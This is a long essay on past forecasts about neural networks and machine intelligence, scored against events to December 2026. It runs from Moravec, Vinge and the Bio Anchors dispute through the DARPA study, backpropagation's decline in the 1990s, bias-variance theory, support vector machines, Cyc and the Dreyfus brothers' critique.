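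The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge relied on the hardware trend without making his own estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1993 he told a NASA conference, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Later in the speech he said, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The first prediction is hard to score because, if superhuman intelligence arrives in 2029, people could still dispute whether the "means" existed in 2023. The second is much clearer because it dates the event itself. Vinge was not forecasting neural networks in particular, and he allowed that superhuman intelligence might come from enhancing people instead of building machines.

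In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) compares several estimates of the brain's computing power and similarly concludes that superhuman AI will arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

| Forecast | Kind of claim | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978: human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade" | Timing | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988: 10 trillion operations a second for $10 million "before 2010" | Timing | Right |
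| Moravec, 1988: humanlike performance in a personal computer in 40 years | Timing | Undecided |
| Moravec, 1991: reptile-like robots from the next decade's computers | Timing | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1998: 100 million MIPS for $1,000 "before 2030" | Timing | Right |
| Moravec, 1998: AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware | Method | Partly right |
| Moravec, 1998: large computers will do the training and pass the results to many machines | Method | Right |
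| Moravec, 1998: multipurpose "universal" robots by 2010 | Timing | Wrong |
| Waltz, 1988: the brain's processing power for $20 million by 2012 | Timing | Wrong |
| Waltz, 1988: machines will absorb book knowledge from text | Possibility | Right |
| Kurzweil, 1990: a computer beats the world chess champion by about 1998 | Timing | Right |
| Kurzweil, 1999: the brain's 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 by about 2020 | Timing | Wrong |
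| Vinge, 1993: "the technological means" for superhuman intelligence within 30 years | Timing | Too vague to score |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Timing | Undecided |
| Bostrom, 1998: superhuman AI by about 2033 | Timing | Undecided |

### Learning curves at Bell Labs

Researchers at Bell Labs often had to choose among several designs for a network that would read handwritten digits, and they used extrapolation to help them choose. Fully training a single network could take three weeks. Training every design on a small set of examples and keeping the best was quicker but risky, because a design that does best with 10,000 examples may fall behind with 50,000.

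Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, proposed predicting each design's final error from a few short training runs. They measured two errors. The training error, on the examples the network has learned from, usually rises as the set grows, because more examples are harder to fit. The test error, on new examples, falls. Both approach the same limit, a:

test error = a + b/n^α

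training error = a − b/n^α

Here n is the number of training examples, and b and α are constants that depend on the network and the task. The two errors add up to 2a, which does not depend on n, and differ by 2b/n^α, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. So a researcher can measure both errors on a few small training sets, read off the constants, and extend the curve to larger ones.

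In an illustration with invented numbers, the test error is 12 percent and the training error is 4 percent with 1,000 training examples, and they are 10 and 6 percent with 4,000. Both pairs add up to 16 percent, so the limit a is half that, or 8 percent. The difference halved from 8 to 4 points when the number of examples quadrupled, so α is ½. Going from 1,000 to 64,000 examples should therefore divide the original 8-point difference by the square root of 64, leaving 1 point. Half of that lies above the limit, so the predicted test error is 8.5 percent.

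Cortes and colleagues tried this on a modified version of LeNet, the laboratory's network for reading digits. They trained it on up to 12,000 examples and predicted that, with all 60,000, it would make less than half as many errors as the original. The result of the full training agreed well with the prediction. They also noticed that learning was slower on harder tasks, where α was smaller, and no existing theory explained this pattern.

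The method worked partly because the extrapolation was modest. It extended to five times as much data on one task, and it predicted the same quantity that the researchers had measured. The limit a is also specific to each network, so more data alone would never bring that network's error below it. The scaling laws of 2020 also covered networks of different sizes. Neither kind of curve shows what level of error corresponds to general intelligence, so using either to predict when it will arrive requires a further assumption.

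### The dispute over biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, revived the brain comparison in 2020 in a report known as Bio Anchors. Unlike Moravec, she estimated the computation needed to *train* a network that could do what a brain does, and then when somebody could afford it, given the trends in chip prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms. She put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100 (Alexander 2022, *Biological Anchors*).

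Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, attacked the whole approach in 2021, in a dialogue that begins with an imaginary Moravec. He argued that the date AI arrives depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing it takes at each level of knowledge. Graphs of hardware trends show only the first. The computing required falls as knowledge grows, and we can't work out how fast from the amount of computing the brain uses. Yudkowsky compared the method to noting that a brain runs on 20 watts and expecting AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

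The argument about the three factors is strong, and it explains why Moravec could be right about hardware but unable to predict when machine intelligence would arrive. The comparison with electricity is much weaker, because more training computation reliably makes a network more capable, while supplying a computer with more power does not in itself improve what it can do.

Yudkowsky was also unfair to Moravec. In the dialogue, Moravec predicts "strong AI" for around 2010. Moravec's 1988 book gave that date for a supercomputer with enough power to run it, and his summary of the book put humanlike performance in personal computers 40 years away.

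Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's calculation was mainly useful as a "soft upper bound". If one expensive method of building transformative AI becomes affordable by a certain year, somebody will probably have used that method or a cheaper one by then. The bound holds only if the expensive method would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". He also did not expect much from mixtures of experts.

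So far Karnofsky has been closer to right. Models descended from GPT-3 are far more capable than it was, and many of the best use mixtures of experts. Their developers also added new kinds of training, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's exact claim about an unchanged design. But he clearly expected the approach to reach its limits much sooner than it did.

Karnofsky also thought Moravec's 1988 forecast was impressive, because most people at the time would have said humanlike machines were nowhere close. Yudkowsky had cited a half-joking law, which he credited to the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Moravec's forecasts don't fit that law, since they went from 10 years away to 20, and then to 40 twice. But he deserves less credit for the 1988 forecast than if it had been his only one, because someone who keeps moving the date will eventually choose a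 good one.

Yudkowsky was right about algorithmic progress, the factor he said was missing from the graphs. Bio Anchors did include an estimate of it, but Cotra said she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving, every two to three years, because she suspected that progress on a narrow test would overstate progress towards transformative AI. Yudkowsky objected that at her rate, researchers could have reproduced the achievements of 2021 with the techniques of 2006 and only about 50 times as much computing.

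In a 2026 review, Alexander reports that Cotra was fairly close on spending and chip prices, but that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, compared with the 1.3 times Cotra had forecast. Some smaller errors were in the same direction, so the effective computation available for training grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. Cotra's model requires that computation to grow roughly a trillionfold, which takes about 22 years at the forecast rate and 12 at the rate Alexander reports.

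When John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the median date moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the basic method was sound, and notes that 2030 matches current opinion. The result is encouraging, but it is not yet a successful forecast, because Crox's figures come largely from 2020 to 2025, the period Cotra was trying to predict. Agreement with current opinion is also a poor test of a method meant to improve on opinion.

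## Promises of the 1980s and the loss of confidence in the 1990s

Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge predicted dates, decades away, for machine intelligence as a whole. In the late 1980s the people who funded, sold and reported on neural networks made shorter-term promises about products and weapons, and several of these had deadlines in the 1990s.

### The DARPA study

In October 1987 DARPA asked MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to find out whether neural networks deserved substantial funding. The study's panels, under Bernard Widrow of Stanford, heard about 250 presentations in five months. The physicist Richard Feynman gave them three questions, which they kept repeating: What good are neural networks? How do you know? What other techniques could do the same job, and how well?

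MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) describes 77 applications. The study's panels examined 11 of them closely and found only four in regular use. The most successful was a single artificial neuron that steadied voice signals on nearly all long-distance telephone lines. The other three were a program that assessed loan applicants, a monitor for a light-bulb production line and a speech recognizer with a vocabulary of 100 words.

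Heavily publicised neural networks often did about as well as competing methods. After 50,000 training trials, a network that classified vowels had the same error rate as the best conventional method. Another learned from 104 sonar echoes to tell a cylinder from a rock on the sea floor, and correctly classified 90 percent of a further 104. According to the panels, this compared favourably with human operators and conventional programs.

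In the foreword to a DARPA study of neural networks, Jasper Lupo, the agency official who sponsored it, gave his personal view that networks would be "the next major advance in computing technology". The study's panels were more cautious in their conclusions. They expected neural networks to find "a niche" and thought it "highly unlikely" that they would replace expert systems or databases. They also warned that too little was known about how long large networks would take to train.

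The panels' boldest forecast was about hardware. They counted "interconnects", or connections, each of which requires one multiplication and one addition every time the network uses it. The simulators of 1988 processed roughly 10⁷ connections a second, compared with 10⁹ for a fly. The panels expected machines with about 10¹⁰ connections, processing 10¹² a second, within five or six years.

The famous comparison with a bee probably comes from these projections, since a honeybee has about a million neurons and perhaps a billion connections, and the projected machines would have had the capacity for that many. Popular Science's *From the archives*, which reprints Naomi Freundlich's article of February 1989, reports DARPA's projection that networks could approach the *complexity* of a bee's nervous system in five years. *Military Funding*, a later account, instead describes a hope of building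 a system with a bee's *intelligence*. That is a much larger promise, because a machine with a billion connections would still have to learn to do what a bee does, such as finding flowers. Craig Fields of DARPA encouraged the confusion between the two by remarking that bees are "pretty smart compared with smart weapons".

Neither version of the prediction came true on time. In 1995 the US navy's research office described the Ni1000, from Intel and Nestor, as the fastest neural network chip. It performed 25 billion interconnects a second, a fortieth of the speed the panels had expected single chips to approach, and stored about 262,000 values. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1994 did about 170 billion arithmetic operations a second, equivalent to 85 billion interconnects. Supercomputers reached a trillion interconnects a second in 1999, roughly five years late, and hardly anyone was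 using them for neural networks.

The funding DARPA announced also fell short of the study's recommendation. The study's recommendations appeared in a separate executive summary. Pennisi's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* gives the proposed budget as more than $400 million over eight years, while *Military Funding* gives $390 million. Either figure is about $50 million a year. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) puts the whole AI and robotics budget of DARPA's main computing office at $47 million in 1987, so the proposal would have more than doubled it. In November 1988, DARPA announced $33 million over 17 months, less than half the proposed annual rate, with a decision about further spending to follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

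### Products for sale, and the navy's second look

Freundlich's article lists the uses promoters had in mind for neural networks. Businesses would get handwriting and face recognition, computer loan officers and computer bond traders. Factories would get quality-control cameras and robot controllers, and the military would get target recognition, self-navigating tanks and missiles that chase their targets. More than 100 companies were working on networks. Nestor already had systems that checked signatures, screened mortgage applications and recognized 11 types of aircraft from any angle.

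Most of these uses eventually arrived. Banks used networks to read checks and detect credit card fraud in the 1990s, but reliable face recognition did not arrive until the 2010s. The article gives no dates, so its predictions count as claims about what was possible, and they were good ones. But impatience set in early. By the summer of 1990, Engineering & Science (1990), the magazine of the California Institute of Technology, was asking why neural nets hadn't "taken over".

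Joel Davis, who managed neural network research for the US Navy, was unusual in revisiting his own prediction in print. In 1985 he wrote that researchers could now develop "realistic and powerful models" of the cell networks behind learning and memory. In the Office of Naval Research's *Science to Applications* (1995), he quoted this and conceded that networks "have not yet revolutionized" intelligent computing. He suggested that the field was in early adolescence and that the near future belonged to hybrids such as commercial text readers, which combined a network with more traditional programs.

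He also reported a success by Mark Gluck of Rutgers University, who had trained a network on the vibrations of healthy helicopter gearboxes. The network compressed each vibration pattern into a small number of units and then reconstructed it, which it could do well only for patterns like those in its training data. A large error therefore meant that something was wrong, even if the fault was new. The network indicated a problem on a Marine Corps helicopter presumed to be sound, and engineers who took the transmission apart found three possibly serious gear faults.

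### Checks, roads and backgammon

Three systems from the 1990s show how much neural networks could do by 2000. One was a check reader from Bell Labs that used a network called LeNet-5. In a 1998 test on business checks, the system read 82 percent of the amounts correctly, misread 1 percent and passed the other 17 percent to a person. Banks considered such a reader worth buying if it could read half the checks with no more than 1 percent errors, so this one met their standard.

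ALVINN, built by Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University, steered a van. Its input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, which fed four hidden units and then 30 output units, one for each steering direction, with about 4,000 weights in all. It learned in a few minutes by watching a person drive, and according to Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997), it drove 90 miles on public highways at 70 miles an hour. A successor, RALPH, which found the road by a hand-designed method, steered for 98 percent of a 1995 trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego that is sometimes credited to ALVINN. People worked the accelerator and brakes on that trip.

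TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM, learned backgammon by playing against itself. After each move, it adjusted its previous estimate of who would win towards its new estimate, and at the end of the game it adjusted its last estimate towards the actual result. A version with 80 hidden units trained on 1.5 million games and then lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. Expert players changed some of their opening moves because of TD-Gammon.

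Two of these networks matched skilled people, but all of them did only one narrow job each. Attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success in other games were mostly disappointing.

### What went wrong with backpropagation

In the 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton says that most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. They believed it couldn't make good use of several hidden layers, except in convolutional networks like LeNet, which apply the same small set of weights to every part of an image. Networks with feedback connections, perhaps the most exciting kind, were the biggest disappointment.

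Hinton instead blames practical causes: computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled data sets were hundreds of times too small, and researchers started deep networks with weights so small that the error signal died out on its way back through the layers. The DARPA panels had recognised the hardware problem. They warned that without better hardware the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness", and it did. They said much less about data.

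AI textbooks of the 1990s reflected the loss of confidence in neural networks. Wooldridge (2022), a computer scientist who went back through his own shelves, found a 1993 book in which Matthew Ginsberg foresaw "serious difficulty if we need 10^12 thresholding elements". So far, that many have not been needed. GPT-3 has only about five million hidden units in the layers that hold most of its weights. In their 1995 textbook, Russell and Norvig explained neural networks thoroughly but judged them an unsuitable basis for AI "in their present form". They did not specify how much a network would have to change to count as a new form.

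### The bias and variance argument

The most serious case against neural networks came from statistics. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) treated a network as a way of estimating an unknown function from examples, and examined where its errors come from.

Imagine training the same network many times, each time on a different random set of examples, D. For some input x, let f(x; D) be the network's answer and let g(x) be the best possible answer. Let m(x) be the average of the network's answers over all the training sets. Then

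average of (f(x; D) − g(x))² = (m(x) − g(x))² + average of (f(x; D) − m(x))².

The first term on the right is the squared bias, the error that remains even after averaging. The second is the variance, which measures how much the answer depends on the accident of which examples turned up. To prove the formula, write f − g as (f − m) + (m − g) and square it. The cross term, 2(f − m)(m − g), averages to zero because f is on average equal to m. (If the correct answers are themselves noisy, the noise adds a third term that no method can remove.)

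Here are two methods with invented numbers, where the best answer is 10:

| Method | Answers from five training sets | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7 | 9 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| Flexible | 6, 7, 10, 13, 14 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The rigid method is consistently wrong, while the flexible one is right on average but unreliable. More data helps the flexible method. If its variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, four times as many examples will cut its error to 2.5, while the rigid method's error will stay above 9.

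A flexible network can learn almost anything given enough examples, but Geman and colleagues thought that hard problems such as vision would require far too many. They proposed accepting some bias but choosing it well, by building the important properties of the task into the system beforehand and using learning to tune them. They called the networks of the time "largely inadequate" for difficult problems in perception, whatever hardware they ran on, and concluded that the fundamental challenge was representation rather than learning.

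LeNet fits this argument well. Its designers chose a good bias by sharing weights across the image, which builds in the knowledge that a stroke looks the same wherever it appears. The sharing also means that the network's 340,000 connections need only 60,000 separate weights.

### Support vector machines

By then the support vector machine was a strong new answer to Feynman's question about other techniques, and it came from the same laboratory as LeNet. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, traces it to 1989, when she was in Paris comparing neural networks with older statistical methods. In 1991, in Larry Jackel's group at Bell Labs, where LeCun also worked, Bernhard Boser implemented an algorithm of Vladimir Vapnik's, and Guyon contributed the kernel trick.

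A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with a flat boundary, and chooses the boundary with the widest gap on either side. If each example x has a label y of +1 or −1, it looks for weights w and a constant b such that

y(w·x + b) ≥ 1

for every example. The gap is 2/‖w‖ wide, so the machine picks the shortest w that works. (A common variant tolerates a few examples on the wrong side.) The problem has a single bowl-shaped minimum, so local minima cannot arise, and only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, affect the answer.

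A flat boundary can't compute XOR. The kernel trick gets round this by comparing examples in a larger space without ever constructing it. For inputs with two numbers,

(x·z)² = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂²,

which is what one would get by first replacing each input with the three features x₁², √2x₁x₂ and x₂². If the inputs are coded as +1 and −1, the middle feature is negative exactly when they differ, so a flat boundary in the new space solves XOR. With 256 pixels and a fourth power in place of the square, there are about 183 million such features, and the computer still only has to multiply two lists of 256 numbers and raise the result to a power.

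Support vector machines were appealing because, as Hinton admits in the lecture, they took less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory. They were also accurate. On the handwritten digits that LeCun and his colleagues used in 1998, a standard support vector machine had an error rate of 1.1 percent, compared with 0.95 percent for LeNet-5. The support vector machine used no prior knowledge about images, and would have done just as well if somebody had scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way.

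Hinton calls the support vector machine a clever reincarnation of the perceptron, because it has one layer of learned weights on top of fixed features. It cannot learn several layers of representation, but in 1998 this looked like a minor limitation.

### Two bets for dinner

On 14 March 1995 Jackel and Vapnik signed two bets, each for a fancy dinner, with LeCun as witness. Almost no other forecasts of the period have agreed terms and a deadline.

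Jackel bet Vapnik that by 14 March 2000 people would understand quantitatively, with clear conditions and bounds, why big neural nets working on large databases are "not so bad". Vapnik added that he would still win if he worked out the bounds himself. Nobody had worked them out by the deadline, so Jackel lost.

Vapnik bet that by 14 March 2005 "no one in his right mind" would use neural nets essentially like those of 1995. Jackel took the other side and won. Banks were still reading checks with networks derived from LeNet, and in 2003 researchers at Microsoft had used a convolutional network to reduce the error rate on handwritten digits to 0.4 percent.

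Hinton's lecture describes both bets and concludes that each man was wrong about the one he proposed. It omits the "right mind" condition in Vapnik's bet, which could have left room to dispute the result. Vapnik was close to right about his colleagues' opinions, though. Support vector machines were still winning the ImageNet contest in 2011, and Fei-Fei Li recalled in her memoir that most people in the field saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass", as Understanding AI reports.

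### Networks that could have memorized everything

The 1992 bias-variance formula is algebra and remains true, but a common assumption about it, that making a network bigger always raises the variance, was wrong.

In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman listed among the field's puzzles why networks with so many weights didn't overfit (learn the accidents of their examples instead of the pattern). A year later Peter Bartlett proved that the size of the weights can matter more than their number. Zhang and colleagues later made the puzzle harder to ignore by showing that image networks can memorize random labels. Yet when they trained one such network, with about 1.6 million weights, on the correct labels and without the usual precautions against overfitting, it got about 86 percent of new photographs right.

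In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described how a model's error on new examples generally changes as the model grows. The error first falls and then rises, in line with the textbooks, and peaks near the size at which the model can just fit every training example. Beyond that size, the error often falls again. At the peak, the model has essentially one way to fit the data, and that fit may swing wildly between the examples. A much larger model can fit them in many ways, and training tends to find a smooth one. In 2018, Brady Neal and colleagues measured bias and variance separately and found that variance fell as width increased in sufficiently wide networks.

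Geman's claim that much must be built in was tested fairly directly in 2020, when researchers at Google applied a transformer to images. It had far less built-in knowledge of pictures than a convolutional network has. It did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet's contest photographs, but as well or better when first trained on 300 million photographs. More data made up for less built-in bias, as the 1992 argument describes. Geman and colleagues had the principle right, but they did not expect anyone to have so much data.

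| Forecast | Kind of claim | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Davis, 1985: "realistic and powerful models" of learning and memory can be developed | Possibility | Too vague to score |
| Lupo, 1988: networks will be "the next major advance in computing technology" | Method | Partly right |
| DARPA panels, 1988: networks will fill "a niche" and not replace expert systems or databases | Method | Partly right |
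| DARPA panels, 1988: 10¹⁰ connections at 10¹² a second within six years | Timing | Wrong |
| DARPA, as reported in 1989: the complexity of a bee's nervous system in five years | Timing | Wrong |
| Promoters, 1989: networks will read handwriting and assess loans | Possibility | Right |
| Geman and colleagues, 1992: the important properties must be built in, not learned | Method | Partly right |
| Russell and Norvig, 1995: networks are unsuitable for AI "in their present form" | Method | Too vague to score |
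| Jackel, 1995: a theory of big networks by 2000 | Timing | Wrong |
| Vapnik, 1995: no such theory by 2000 | Timing | Right |
| Vapnik, 1995: nobody sensible uses 1995-style networks by 2005 | Timing | Wrong |

Lupo was half right, because neural networks did become a major advance, but only after the web and the smartphone. The panels were right about databases but greatly underestimated the niche that networks would fill. On the whole, the promoters chose a good method but were badly wrong about when it would succeed. Doubters judged the 1990s correctly and drew the wrong conclusions from that decade.

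### Whether doubt was reasonable in 1995

Losing confidence in neural networks was plainly reasonable for someone choosing a method in 1995. AlexNet took nearly six days to train on two graphics cards. A good workstation of 1995 was perhaps 30,000 times slower, so the same job would have taken more than 400 years. The photographs used to train it didn't exist yet either. When Li's group planned ImageNet in 2007, they estimated that students would need over 18 years to select and label the pictures, and only an online marketplace for small paid tasks brought this down to about two. Wooldridge, who saw networks as complementary to other methods, thinks it was not necessarily unreasonable to regard them as marginal.

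Doubts about the method's long-term prospects were less well founded. Support vector machines had matched networks on small images of single digits, but this was weak evidence about photographs or speech, where the useful features are much harder to specify in advance. The lack of a theory was a poor reason to expect failure, since networks were already reading checks without one. The learning curves of 1993 and the falling price of computing together gave grounds to expect that networks would keep improving. Jackel had helped to measure those curves, but he bet a dinner on a theoretical result rather than on further improvement.

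## Whether general intelligence needs more than one trained network

Several well-known thinkers of the 1980s and 1990s held some version of the view that neural networks, even if they kept improving, would supply only part of an intelligent machine. They disagreed about what was missing. Papert and Minsky wanted many different mechanisms, while the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wanted millions of facts written down by hand. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart suspected that a machine would need a body, and the mathematician Roger Penrose thought that no computer of any kind would be enough.

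### Many mechanisms in one mind

Papert criticized symbolic AI as much as connectionism in his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?*, available on the Daily Papert site. Newell believed that all knowledge could take the form of rules in a kind of program called a production system, and the connectionists were confident that networks would provide universal mechanisms. Papert did not expect an "ultimate victory" for either side. He expected AI researchers to stop looking for universal mechanisms and to study how kinds of knowing differ.

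He compared both camps to a biologist who tries to explain a tiger's stripes by working out how life began. The comparison has held up as a point about explanation. The leading language models share much of their basic design, but that doesn't explain why they can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis yet fail to plan a research project to Epoch's standard. The comparison was wrong as a forecast about research, because the transformer spread from translation to images, sound and computer code, and researchers looked harder than ever for one method that works on everything.

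In *The Society of Mind* (1987), Minsky proposed a theory of what the many mechanisms might be. He described a mind as a large collection of simple agents, none of them intelligent alone. The agents form agencies that represent things in different ways, and other agencies manage those. Minsky (1990) applied the theory to neural networks in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*. He suggested that hearing "Mary gave Jack the book" prompts a picture of the scene, a sense of how it feels to hand something over, a script for giving, and assumptions about what the two people want. If one of these doesn't help, another can take over. The agencies do not understand how the others work, so each learns to exploit the others' results.

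Minsky thought both camps were imitating physics, which explains a great deal with a few principles. He wanted them to imitate biology, because evolution had given the brain thousands of specialized parts. He expected the designers of artificial minds to combine learning machines with "huge pre-programmed reservoirs of commonsense knowledge".

He wrote that a trained network "can do only what it has learned to do", and that giving it another job would generally require a complete change of its weights. Users of GPT-3 changed its job by changing the text they gave it, without changing its weights. In 2022 DeepMind went further with Gato, a single transformer of about 1.2 billion weights that captioned images, chatted, played video games and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. Using the same weights for every task, it reached at least half of expert performance on more than 450 of 604 tasks.

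Minsky also considered building "one single, huge net" that would learn everything by itself. He granted that this was possible in principle, since evolution had produced brains through a kind of learning, but thought it hopeless in practice because evolution had taken a billion years. He overlooked that a network can learn from what people have written, and so use the results of evolution without repeating it.

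Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, reached a similar position in *AI: Great Expectations* (1988), a column for a manufacturing magazine. He doubted that there was "a single key to intelligence". He thought intelligence was a "vast, complex collection of simpler processes" that researchers would have to unlock "one by one", and he expected this work to produce a steady flow of practical ideas.

The predicted practical ideas did come. For about 20 years, separate teams built separate systems for speech, vision and translation, which seemed to support the prediction that general intelligence would need more than one network. GPT-3 then learned translation, programming and question answering together from the same text. It is less clear that gradient descent was enough by itself, because the method also needed the attention mechanism, enormous amounts of data and suitable chips.

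### Brooks's review of his own column

In 2025 Brooks republished the column with a commentary. He thought its optimism had been well founded, and revisited two old predictions he had used in 1988 as examples of hype.

Edmund Berkeley predicted in 1949 that machines would act as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. Brooks now counts the first two as fulfilled. But Berkeley based the prediction on how fast the computers of his day could multiply, and by Brooks's figures the machines that finally did these jobs are about 100 billion times faster. Brooks therefore calls Berkeley "directionally right" but says Berkeley had no real way of knowing whether or when it would happen.

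The other prediction came from Bernard Widrow, who later led the DARPA panels. In 1988 Brooks wrote that a Stanford professor had expected programming to be obsolete by 1963 because people would converse with neural networks in English. Brooks later reread Widrow's 1962 paper and found a milder claim. Widrow had connected six artificial neurons, with 102 weights in all, to an IBM computer and planned to expand to 1,500 weights within a year. He wrote that people would teach such a machine "with the language of men" instead of programming it. The closing paragraph that Brooks quotes gives no date for this and does not mention English. Brooks admits that he overstated Widrow's prediction but still considers the prediction unwarranted.

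Brooks is right that Berkeley's forecast was unwarranted, even if its direction was right. Fast multiplication was equally good evidence for all three of Berkeley's machines, and by Brooks's count one of them still doesn't exist, although many people do confide in chatbots. Evidence that can't separate the successes from the failures is a poor basis for a forecast.

Widrow deserves more credit. His machine had learned to make complex pattern discriminations even though bad soldering and other faults kept a quarter of its weights from adapting. That was real evidence that a machine could be taught and could work around its own defects, but it was hardly any evidence about language. Widrow had good reason to pursue the research but little basis for predicting its result. Brooks added the deadline that made him look foolish.

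"Directionally right" is also a very forgiving standard, because almost any forecast without a date or a size can eventually meet it. Brooks applies it to himself on the grounds that the 1962 claims needed decades of work and more than a billion times as many weights (about 117 million times as many for GPT-3). His own evidence in 1988 was a history of booms followed by disappointments. This gave him good reason to expect another disappointment, which came in the 1990s, but it did not show whether intelligence depends on one mechanism or many.

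### Common sense entered by hand

Lenat's Cyc project was the largest project based on the belief that learning would not be enough. He began it in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that expert systems failed on unexpected problems because they lacked everyday knowledge. They said machine learning and language understanding had failed to scale up for the same reason, so people would have to enter that knowledge first.

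The team worked through encyclopedia articles, encoding the stated facts and then whatever the writer had assumed the reader already knew. One example was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. For Cyc to draw the same inference, the team had to encode that people react only to events they are aware of, that only the living are aware of anything, and that news of famous people travels, especially to their rivals. To explain why news travels, they had to add that people are curious and want to seem important.

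They set a horizon of roughly ten years and, unusually, described what failure at each milestone would mean. They aimed early on to represent an example of each of about 400 kinds of article. If they could not do this after a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project". They estimated that a desk encyclopedia of 30,000 articles would take about 150 person-years. In 1985 each new article required dozens of new commonsense entries, and they guessed that this would fall to about one entry for every ten articles.

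By 1990 the target had grown to a knowledge base on the order of 100 million axioms, according to the abstract of *Cyc: Toward Programs with Common Sense*. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported about a million axioms after a person-century of work. At that rate of 10,000 per person-year, 100 million would have taken 10,000 person-years. The team had also learned that most common sense holds only in context. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery.

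Lenat planned for this knowledge to form a critical mass, and for Cyc to learn more by reading from the mid-1990s. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a new company, Lucid, that was selling applications of Cyc, such as helping the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. But Liu, in *Cyc*, counts 30 million rules after 40 years, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. According to the passages of Liu's essay quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough that never came. Liu's totals work out to 15,000 rules per person-year, only one and a half times the 1995 rate. Some of the labour went into software and applications, but a system that had begun to teach itself should have grown far faster.

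In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. Lenat also wrote that statistics about words "do not resolve such questions". In 2020 GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, got about 88 percent of a standard set of 273 such puzzles right. Some of them had appeared in its training text, but leaving those out lowered the score only slightly.

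He was right that the puzzles take knowledge of the world, but wrong about where a machine could get it. He thought facts such as "You have to be awake to eat" were too obvious for anyone to publish. Writers rarely state such facts, but their stories are consistent with them, so a network can learn them by learning to predict what comes next.

The remaining case for Cyc is about trust. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which Lenat wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, treats language models and Cyc as opposite extremes. People have checked every Cyc axiom by hand, while almost none of a language model's knowledge is explicit. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) argues that the lack of large commonsense knowledge bases still hinders practical applications. That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim than saying machines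 cannot acquire common sense without such a knowledge base. Lenat wrote in 1995 that experience would settle whether Cyc was necessary, and experience has largely shown that it is not necessary for general ability.

### A body and human concerns

Hubert Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, both of the University of California at Berkeley, had expected projects like Cyc to fail. Their paper *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) argued that common sense is mostly know-how. A child who plays with liquids and solids for years may learn to recognize typical cases and respond to them without any theory of how matter behaves. If there is no such theory, nobody can write it down as rules.

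Networks had an advantage here because they did not require a theory of every domain. The brothers did not predict whether networks would succeed, and thought they might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail". They expected the problem of common sense to return as a problem about generalization. Griffiths and colleagues give a small example of the difficulty, in which one string fits two generalizations and favours neither. Someone who learns that "1,2 -> 3" is valid might guess that "3,4 -> 5" is valid too, because it also counts upwards, or that "3,4 -> 3" is, because it shares more characters with the original.

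A designer can rule out a network's unwanted guesses, but the network then has only the designer's common sense about one kind of situation. The Dreyfus brothers suggested that a network might need the brain's size, architecture and initial connections to generalize as people do. To learn humanlike associations from its own "experiences", it would also have to share human needs, desires and emotions and have "a humanlike body".

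Language models have no bodies, yet they usually generalize in ways people find sensible. They learn what is similar or relevant from text written by people who have bodies and desires. This makes it hard to defend the popular version of the Dreyfus brothers' claim, that a machine without a body can't have common sense. Their actual claim was about a network that learns from its own experience, and a language model learns mostly from other people's. Nobody has trained a network from its own experience on a comparable scale, so that claim is undecided.

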